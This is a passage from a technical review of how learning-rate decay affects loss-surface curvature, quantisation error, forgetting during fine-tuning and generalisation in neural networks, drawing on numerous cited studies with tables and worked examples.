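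Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured quantisation error as the relative increase in loss after rounding. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the 4-bit error rose early in training, stayed fairly constant for trillions of tokens, then climbed sharply when the learning rate decayed. The unrounded model's validation loss fell during the same decay. In OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, the 3-bit error grew slowly under a cosine schedule and quickly during a short linear decay at the end.

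The amount of training data does not explain this pattern in Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' 160-million-weight transformer. Its quantisation error after decay was similar in runs of 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. Earlier studies had concluded that models become harder to quantise as they train on more data, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced that trend with cosine schedules. With warmup-stable-decay schedules, however, the error grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight model and did not grow in the 160-million-weight model.

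They also compared the loss surfaces of models trained at different peak learning rates. In models trained at lower rates, rounding moved the weights a shorter distance but raised the loss more. The larger increase in loss therefore cannot be due to a larger rounding error, which suggests that these models have higher curvature.

The surge in quantisation error during decay also suggests that the curvature rose relative to the size of the weights, and not only because the weights shrank. Halving the weights of a normalised layer raises the measured curvature, but quantisation methods scale their rounding to the range of the weights, so the rounding errors would also halve and the damage would stay the same.

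Factors other than the final learning rate also affect quantisation error. One cosine run had a lower error than a warmup-stable-decay run, even though its learning rate was lower for much of the decay. Its peak rate was much higher, which may have led it to a flatter region of the loss. After pretraining, SmolLM3's error fell when its developers trained it on longer texts and rose when they trained it on reasoning data.

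Averaging weights can provide some of the benefit of decay. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained at a constant learning rate and averaged recent checkpoints. Before quantisation, the averaged model had a lower loss than the latest checkpoint but a higher loss than models trained with decay. After 3-bit quantisation, it had the lowest loss of these models. The researchers report that averaging led to wider minima, so averaging and decay can both lower the loss but affect curvature differently.

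### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning can make a model lose some of what it learned in pretraining, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain the connection to curvature with a quadratic approximation. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ and the pretraining gradient is close to zero, the pretraining loss rises by about

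½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖²κ,

where κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the loss curves along their path. Neither the sharpness nor the trace measures κ directly, and the approximation can fail when the weights move far.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints from across pretraining for 500 steps on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of assistant dialogues, and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. Forgetting increased just when the pretraining learning rate decayed and the noise-based curvature measure rose, most clearly at high fine-tuning rates. In separate experiments on four models with about 1 billion weights, a lower fine-tuning rate preserved more general ability at the same fine-tuning loss. Developers who start from a sharp model can therefore reduce forgetting by fine-tuning at a lower learning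 rate.

Decay usually improves the model before fine-tuning, so its lower pretraining loss has to be weighed against its higher curvature. Yano and colleagues compared loss and scores, using the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. Each entry below is the difference between the constant-rate model and the best result from any decaying schedule, in nats for the loss and points for the scores. In the mid-training rows, the models had an extra stage of training on selected data before fine-tuning, and the constant rate continued through that stage.

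| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens and mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

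Skipping the learning-rate decay made every model worse before fine-tuning but better afterwards. The gains after fine-tuning were small, at most 1.4 points.

The first row allows a rough estimate of when a decayed model should still have the lower pretraining loss after fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning moves both models equally far and raises the constant-rate model's pretraining loss by f. If the decayed model has 2.5 times the curvature along that path, its loss rises by 2.5f. The decayed model's loss started 0.071 lower, so it remains lower if f is below about 0.047. Decay is therefore a better choice for a model that developers will use unchanged or modify only slightly.

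Yano and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.709 between the Hessian trace after pretraining and the score after fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that curvature causes the difference in scores. The comparison has only seven models, each with 1 billion weights, and a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The constant-rate model also differs from the others in its pretraining loss.

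### Overtraining

Longer pretraining can improve a language model but make it perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They did not see this effect in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

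The released OLMo checkpoints came from a single run with a decaying learning rate, so the later ones had been trained on more tokens and had also reached a lower learning rate. To separate these effects, Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. In every run, the learning rate decayed to zero on a cosine schedule. They then added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights, and the resulting drop in performance grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

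The schedule could contribute to this result, although the final learning rate cannot explain it, because that was zero in every run. A cosine schedule stretched over more tokens spends more steps at every rate, including the low ones, so curvature has more time to grow toward the higher limit that low rates allow. This would also fit Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' finding that quantisation error grew with the token count under cosine schedules but grew less, or not at all, under warmup-stable-decay. Neither group tested this explanation by varying the number of steps at low rates separately from the total token count.

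### Keeping sharpness low during pretraining

Watts and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by changing how they pretrained models with 20 million to 150 million weights. One method was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Each SAM step first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, but it roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

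Watts and colleagues compared SAM with AdamW on a 60-million-weight model trained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on computer code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss rose by 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW, an 80 per cent reduction in forgetting. Before fine-tuning, SAM's pretraining loss was similar or slightly worse. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models at equal pretraining loss, which suggests that the difference is not fully explained by SAM training more slowly and stopping at an earlier, less sensitive stage.

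Raising the peak learning rate alone also reduced forgetting, even when the rate was high enough to worsen the pretraining loss. Watts and colleagues also varied the length of the final decay, in which the rate fell to a tenth of its peak. A decay over the last 20 per cent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest decay they tried, over the last 5 per cent, gave the best balance between learning the new task and forgetting the old one.

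SAM may not be needed for all of pretraining. Watts and colleagues took an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard recipe. The SAM version forgot 31 per cent less after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and lost 40 per cent less performance after 4-bit quantisation. The extra stage used just over 1 per cent of the model's training tokens, so even at twice the usual compute per step, it added little to the total.

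## Whether lower sharpness explains better generalisation

Test accuracy often jumps within a few epochs of a step decay. Lower sharpness is not necessary for this kind of improvement, because when the learning rate decays in language models, their loss on held-out text falls while their curvature usually rises. Lower sharpness might still explain why networks like the ResNet-32 of Ghorbani and colleagues, whose sharpness fell after the cut, do better on new images.

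Besides the jump, an explanation has to account for why a network trained at a high learning rate and then a low one usually ends with better test accuracy than a network trained at the low rate throughout. Test error is also different from the generalisation gap, which is the test error minus the training error. If a cut in the learning rate lowers the test and training errors equally, the network does better on new data but the gap stays the same.

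### Why flatness might help

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made an influential argument for flat minima in 1997. As Wang and Roberts (2024) explain in *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, the argument rests on description length. A flat solution takes less information to write down because its parameters can be recorded less precisely. It is therefore simpler, and simpler solutions should generalise better. Moving a distance s from a minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λs², so the loss rises by less than Δ as long as s is below √(2Δ/λ). If λ is 100 times smaller, this tolerance is ten times larger, and recording the position along that direction takes about 3.3 fewer bits.

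A more geometric argument is that the training and test losses may have minima in different places. Suppose the two losses have the same shape, but the test minimum lies 0.1 away along the sharpest direction. A network at the training minimum then has an extra test loss of 1.0 if the curvature in that direction is 200, but only 0.1 if it is 20.

This assumes that the minimum shifts equally far in sharp and flat directions, which is not true in general. In linear regression with noisy labels and plenty of data, the squared shift along a direction with curvature λ is on average proportional to 1/λ. The extra test loss is ½λ times the squared shift, so on average it is the same in every direction.

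*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) credits Keskar and colleagues (2016) with showing empirically that networks trained with large batches do worse on test data, and that this drop in performance correlates with sharpness. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) also found that larger batches led to larger top eigenvalues in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. But regularised networks tended to have larger eigenvalues than unregularised ones and still generalised better, so the correlation between sharpness and worse generalisation did not hold when regularisation varied.

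PAC-Bayes bounds offer a more formal argument. They apply to a network whose weights w carry random noise, and they limit its generalisation gap by how far the distribution of noisy weights is from a prior distribution chosen before training. If both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the prior is centred on w₀, the limit on the gap in error rate is roughly

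‖w − w₀‖ / (2σ√m),

where m is the number of training examples. With a distance of 20, σ = 0.1 and 50,000 examples, this is 0.45. A flatter network that tolerates σ = 0.2 without a higher training error has a limit of 0.22.

The bound depends on the distance as well as the flatness, and it is only an upper limit, so a sharp network can still generalise well. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) reports that almost all existing bounds are too loose to be informative about modern networks, though researchers have obtained meaningful PAC-Bayes bounds by optimising over many noise distributions.

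### Rescaling a network to make it sharp

Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that one can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function that the network computes. Take a two-layer network with one hidden ReLU unit, whose output is v·max(0, ux). Multiplying u by a positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves every output unchanged. For a single training example with x = 1, target 1 and loss ½(uv − 1)², every positive pair with uv = 1 fits exactly, and the sharpness there is u² + v²:

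| u | v | Output at x = 1 | Sharpness | Rescaled sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 | 2 |

All three networks make the same predictions on all data, so the raw sharpness cannot by itself determine how well a network generalises.

One reply is that ordinary training may never produce such lopsided weights. Another is to use a measure that rescaling does not affect, such as the one in the last column, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after multiplying the entry in row i and column j by |wᵢwⱼ|. Adaptive sharpness extends this idea to larger movements by measuring the largest rise in the loss when each weight can move only by an amount proportional to its own size. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the rescalings possible in residual networks and, apart from a small approximation, in vision transformers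 do not change it. For fully scale-invariant networks, spherical sharpness serves a similar purpose.

Adaptive sharpness still falls when a confident classifier's outputs grow, even though the predicted classes stay the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compute a version that divides each example's outputs by their standard deviation across the classes. Dinh and colleagues' objection no longer applies after these corrections, so experiments can test whether flatness predicts generalisation.

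### Correlations in small image classifiers

The best evidence that flatness explains generalisation comes from Jiang and colleagues, who trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each. They stopped each run when the cross-entropy reached about 0.01, which keeps differences in training loss from causing most of the differences in curvature.

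They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap, and the correlation is the average over all pairs. They also computed it separately for networks that differed in only one setting. The table below shows two of their measures, both based on how far the weights can move in the worst direction before the training error exceeds 10 per cent. The last column gives the correlation for a simple guess based on the setting alone, for example that a higher learning rate means a smaller gap.

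| Setting that varied | Sharpness bound | Sharpness relative to weight size | Guess from the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Batch size | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Weight decay | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Width | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Dropout | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| All settings together | 0.40 | 0.48 | |

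Sharpness measures did best overall among the more than 40 measures tested. But in the first row, sharpness predicted the generalisation gap hardly better than the learning rate did. This result would be expected whether a high learning rate improves generalisation by lowering sharpness or affects the two independently.

Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by testing how much information a measure gives about the generalisation gap when any two of the settings are already known. Sharpness relative to weight size scored 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. A random measure scored 0.0001, and the true gap with added noise of standard deviation 0.05 scored 0.050. Sharpness therefore carries information that no two settings supply, but they did not control for all seven settings at once.

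A measure that predicts generalisation well on average can also fail in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from the same study and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation in at least one experimental environment, though some were quite reliable in 90 per cent of environments on a dataset of house numbers alone.

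*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It derives a formula for an upper bound on the largest Hessian eigenvalue in smooth networks. The bound closely tracked the true eigenvalue and was associated with the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, on test data. But about 90 per cent of the solutions had low bounds and the rest were outliers, so the bound might identify a few bad solutions without ranking the others.

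### Sharpness as a record of the learning rate

Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for the same correlation in larger models. They found support for neither the strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error, nor the weak one, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp ones do too.

Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Another comparison covered 72 versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. The versions with the lowest ImageNet error could not be identified from their sharpness. On sketches and other unusual images, the flatter versions consistently did worse.

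The learning rate explains much of this. Higher fine-tuning rates led to flatter versions of CLIP, but they also changed more of what the model had learned from its much larger original dataset, which worsened its performance on unusual images. But a high rate often helps when a classifier is trained from scratch. In both cases sharpness falls as the learning rate rises, so whether lower sharpness appears to help depends on whether the higher rate helps.

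If sharpness mainly tracks the learning rate, its correlation with test error should disappear when the rate does not vary. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. On one set of test sentences, the copies' error rates ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, but no correlation with sharpness exceeded 0.04. Wang and Roberts report preliminary evidence that sharpness does not always distinguish better models from worse ones when the learning rate is fixed and the initial weights vary.

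*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) gives an example of the same confusion, in molecular and biological prediction tasks. Its proposed signal of generalisation appeared strongly related to the largest Hessian eigenvalue, but most of the relationship disappeared after controlling for the learning rate. The largest eigenvalue was about 12 to 14 per cent of the trace, so it missed most of the curvature, but using the trace instead did not help.

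Differences in architecture and dataset size do not fully explain why the results differ from those of Jiang and colleagues. Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1 per cent training error. Among networks trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the networks, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 for another. For vision transformers trained on the same images, the correlation was weak even among networks with the same augmentation.

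The right measure of flatness also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable rescaling, average-case sharpness at a minimum is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), both measures are 1. For (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), average-case sharpness is higher, at 2, but worst-case sharpness is lower, at 0.5. The average-case measure is the better guide if the true relationship involves only a few inputs, and the worst-case measure is better if it involves many inputs equally.

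Measuring sharpness separately for each layer may recover some of its connection to generalisation. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) also found that flatter fine-tuned CLIP models did worse on unusual images. But layer-wise sharpness captured how well models generalised if their weights lay between those of the original and fine-tuned versions.

### Interventions on the largest eigenvalue

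A correlation cannot show whether lowering sharpness improves generalisation, so Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, changed the training procedure in several ways and compared the effects on sharpness and test accuracy:

- Higher learning rates lowered sharpness at every batch size, but their benefit for generalisation sometimes vanished with large batches.
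- Sharpness-aware minimisation also lowered sharpness at every batch size, and its benefit vanished with large batches too.
- Raising the learning rate and the batch size together changed sharpness without affecting generalisation.
- Too much dropout made generalisation worse while lowering sharpness.
- Batch normalisation improved generalisation without consistently lowering sharpness.

The third result fits the idea that SGD noise matters more than sharpness. Raising the learning rate and batch size together leaves the noise in the weights roughly unchanged but lowers the stability limit, which can lower sharpness. If sharpness were the main cause of good generalisation, these networks should have generalised better.

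Flatness could still play some role in generalisation, because the results concern only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Each intervention also changes things other than sharpness, so a harmful side effect could have cancelled a benefit of lower sharpness.

Jastrzębski and colleagues found a way to make a network sharper without making it worse. Their method, Nudged-SGD, computes the sharpest directions of the Hessian at the start of each epoch. It then multiplies the part of each step along those directions by a factor such as 0.01 and leaves the rest unchanged. These smaller steps allow the network to enter regions where ordinary SGD would be unstable. With 20 such directions, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue peaked at about 8,000, compared with about 150 under ordinary SGD.

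Jastrzębski and colleagues used the same ResNet-32 as in their comparison of starting rates. In the second row, the method shortened the steps along fewer than 20 directions.

| Method and starting rate | Hessian Frobenius norm | Test accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, 0.01 | 324 | 86.6% | 0.017 |
| Nudged-SGD, 0.01 | 1,019 | 87.3% | 0.013 |
| Nudged-SGD, 20 directions, 0.01 | About 1,100 | 88% | About 0.01 |
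| SGD, 0.1 | 25 | 88.0% | 0.001 |

The flatter of the two SGD networks generalised better, but lower sharpness may not be the reason. Nudged-SGD with 20 directions produced a network as accurate as the flattest one, although its Hessian norm was 44 times as large.

Part of that difference arises because the training loss was about ten times lower in the last row, which shrinks the curvature of cross-entropy. The first two rows are more informative because their losses are similar, and in those rows the sharper network was slightly more accurate.

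Jastrzębski and colleagues averaged their results over only two random seeds, so differences of less than a point are uncertain. The gain in accuracy appeared on CIFAR-100, but the two methods generalised about equally well on Fashion-MNIST. They also did not correct the norm for the size of the weights. The experiment is good evidence that a flat endpoint is not necessary for this level of accuracy, but it does not show that sharpness helps.

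### Less noise lowers training and test loss together

The simplest rival explanation of the jump is that cutting the learning rate removes noise from the weights. Suppose the training loss is ½λx² and the test loss is ½λ(x − a)², where a is the distance between their minima. If noise gives x a variance v around zero, the average test loss is

½λa² + ½λv.

The first term comes from the mismatch between the two losses, and the second comes from the noise. The average training loss contains only the second term. In the earlier worked example, the tenfold cut in the learning rate lowers the second term, ½λv, from 0.05 to 0.0026, so both losses fall by 0.047. The sharpness and the gap between the two losses stay the same.

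If cutting the learning rate helps by reducing SGD noise, it should help much less in full-batch training, which has no such noise. You et al. trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with the whole training set in every batch. The final training loss and test accuracy were almost the same no matter when they cut the learning rate. With small batches, the same kind of network improved clearly after the cut and never reached that level without one.

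Wang and Roberts found that a cut could even do harm in full-batch training. They trained ResNet-20 classifiers on a fixed set of 500,000 augmented CIFAR-10 images and switched some of them to a low learning rate once they reached a given training accuracy. These are the resulting validation accuracies, in per cent:

| Starting rate | No cut | Cut at 98% training accuracy | Cut at 90% training accuracy |
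|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 86.06 | 85.57 | 83.01 |
| 0.8 | 86.53 | 85.90 | 83.52 |
| 1.6 | 86.95 | 86.66 | 84.56 |
| 3.2 | 87.32 | 86.92 | 84.98 |

In full-batch training, which has no minibatch noise, every cut to the learning rate lowered the final accuracy. Earlier cuts lowered it more, so time at the high rate was useful. Noise removal is therefore a good explanation for the jump in accuracy after a cut under SGD, although full-batch and small-batch training also differ in other ways.

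Kaichao You and colleagues reject one version of the noise explanation, in which decay only makes the network more likely to reach a good minimum. They argue that a network at the high rate should then also reach one occasionally, so its best result should match the results after decay, which they did not observe. But the prediction fails when the noise acts in many directions at once. If d independent directions contribute equally to the excess loss, its standard deviation is √(2/d) of its mean. For 1,000 directions this is 4.5 per cent, and for the 5 million that Liu and colleagues estimated in GPT-2, it is 0.06 per cent. The weights would almost never be close to the minimum in every direction at the same time, so the best result at the high rate should be considerably worse than the results after decay.

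### Patterns that the network learns late

Kaichao You and colleagues propose instead that a high learning rate keeps the network from memorising noisy data, and that cutting the rate then allows it to learn more complex patterns.

They define the complexity of a dataset as the average entropy of the inputs within each class, which is higher when a class contains more distinct patterns. To test the idea, they built a dataset with ten classes. Half of the examples contained only simple patterns, drawn from 10 per class, and the other half contained only complex patterns, drawn from 100 per class. If the patterns in each class are equally common, the two halves have complexities of 3.3 and 6.6 bits. They fed the two kinds of pattern into the network through separate channels so that they could measure accuracy on each. They report that decay improved learning of the complex patterns.

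The complexity of the patterns a network learns is usually impossible to compute for real images, so the evidence there is indirect. More complex patterns should be more specific to their dataset, and You et al. report that patterns learned in the later stages of training transferred less well to other datasets. This explanation is compatible with noise removal, because noise in the weights may prevent the network from learning fine details at the high learning rate.

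Li, Wei and Ma proved in 2019 that, on a constructed dataset, a two-layer network trained first at a high learning rate and then at a low one generalises better than the same network trained at a low rate from the start. The difference comes from the order in which the network learns two kinds of pattern. Some patterns are easy to fit but noisy, so the network needs many examples to learn them well, while others are hard to fit but need only a few examples to generalise.

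At a low learning rate, the network soon learns the hard-to-fit patterns. It can then classify every example that contains one, so it stops learning about the noisy patterns from those examples. At a high rate, SGD noise prevents it from learning the hard-to-fit patterns, so it has to learn the noisy ones from all the examples that contain them. It then learns the hard-to-fit patterns after the rate drops.

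Li, Wei and Ma also added a small, easily memorised patch to CIFAR-10 images. A network trained with a low initial rate relied on the patch early and did worse on unmodified images, while one with a high initial rate did not use the patch until the rate was cut. In this explanation, the networks differ in what they learned, and any difference in sharpness could be a by-product.

### A benefit with constant curvature

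Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, shows that the order of learning can matter even in a linear regression with two weights, where the Hessian never changes. Each input is one of two types, both equally common, and each weight affects only one type. With three training examples, there is a probability of 3/4 that two have one type and one has the other. If a and b are the errors in the two weights, with a belonging to the more frequent type in the sample, then

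training loss = ⅔a² + ⅓b²,
test loss = ½a² + ½b².

Training stops when the training loss reaches a small value ε. The test loss is then 0.75ε if all of the remaining error is in a, and 1.5ε if it is all in b.

The learning rate determines which error remains when training stops. The training loss has curvature 4/3 along a and 2/3 along b, so with very small steps a shrinks faster and most of the final error is in b. At a rate of 1.5, the stability limit for a, each step multiplies a by −1 and b by 0, so a changes sign without shrinking, while b reaches its correct value in one step. Cutting the learning rate then lets a shrink until training stops.

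When training starts from a = b = 1 and stops at a training loss of 0.01, the test loss is 0.0146 if the steps are small throughout and 0.0075 if the high rate comes first. The sharpness is 4/3 in both runs.

The example depends on stopping early, because both runs would eventually reach the same minimum. Nakkiran argues that this resembles training with cross-entropy, which also stops before the loss reaches its minimum. But the model in the example has only one minimum, whereas a real network's initial learning rate can influence which region of the loss the network settles in. The example proves that a schedule can improve generalisation without lowering sharpness, but it does not prove that this mechanism dominates in practice.

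### Large learning rates in full-batch training

Full-batch training has no SGD noise, so it can be used to test whether large steps improve generalisation on their own. Wang and Roberts trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, at learning rates from well below the stability limit up to the point of divergence. They continued every run until training accuracy exceeded 99.99 per cent, so that test accuracy reflected the generalisation gap. Test accuracy hardly changed below the stability limit, rose sharply above it, and fell again at the highest rates.

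One explanation is that bursts of instability improve generalisation by moving the weights to flatter regions. During a burst, the sharpest eigenvectors of the Hessian rotate away from their earlier directions, which may let the network explore a wider area. In the CIFAR-10 runs, training longer at a high learning rate before the cut usually led to lower final sharpness and higher accuracy. This supports flatness as the explanation, but Wang and Roberts doubt that sharpness is the cause. They found that the amount of rotation was sometimes a better predictor of generalisation than sharpness.

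In some models, large learning rates make generalisation worse. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, trained linear recurrent networks to predict the next value in a sequence. Such a network stores information about past inputs in a hidden state, which it multiplies by the same matrix W at every time step. They trained on sequences of 4, 8 or 16 time steps and tested on sequences of 10,000.

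The networks were large enough that every solution with the lowest training loss made the same predictions up to the training horizon. Beyond that horizon, the predictions could differ arbitrarily because they depend on higher powers of W. For example, the influence of an old input fades if an eigenvalue of W that affects the output is 0.99, but grows by a factor of about 10⁴³ over 10,000 steps if the eigenvalue is 1.01.

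At the two lowest learning rates shown, 0.016 and 0.017, training stayed below the edge of stability, and the networks predicted long sequences almost as well as the best possible predictor. Every run that reached the edge of stability failed on long sequences. Among those runs, higher learning rates led to flatter minima but also to larger eigenvalues of W and larger errors.

Kamber and Parhi conjecture, but have not proved, that solutions with larger eigenvalues of W can be flatter, which would explain why high learning rates favour them. These runs used a constant learning rate and a linear model, so they do not show what a step decay would do. Earlier work on transformers found the opposite, that higher learning rates improved performance on longer sequences.
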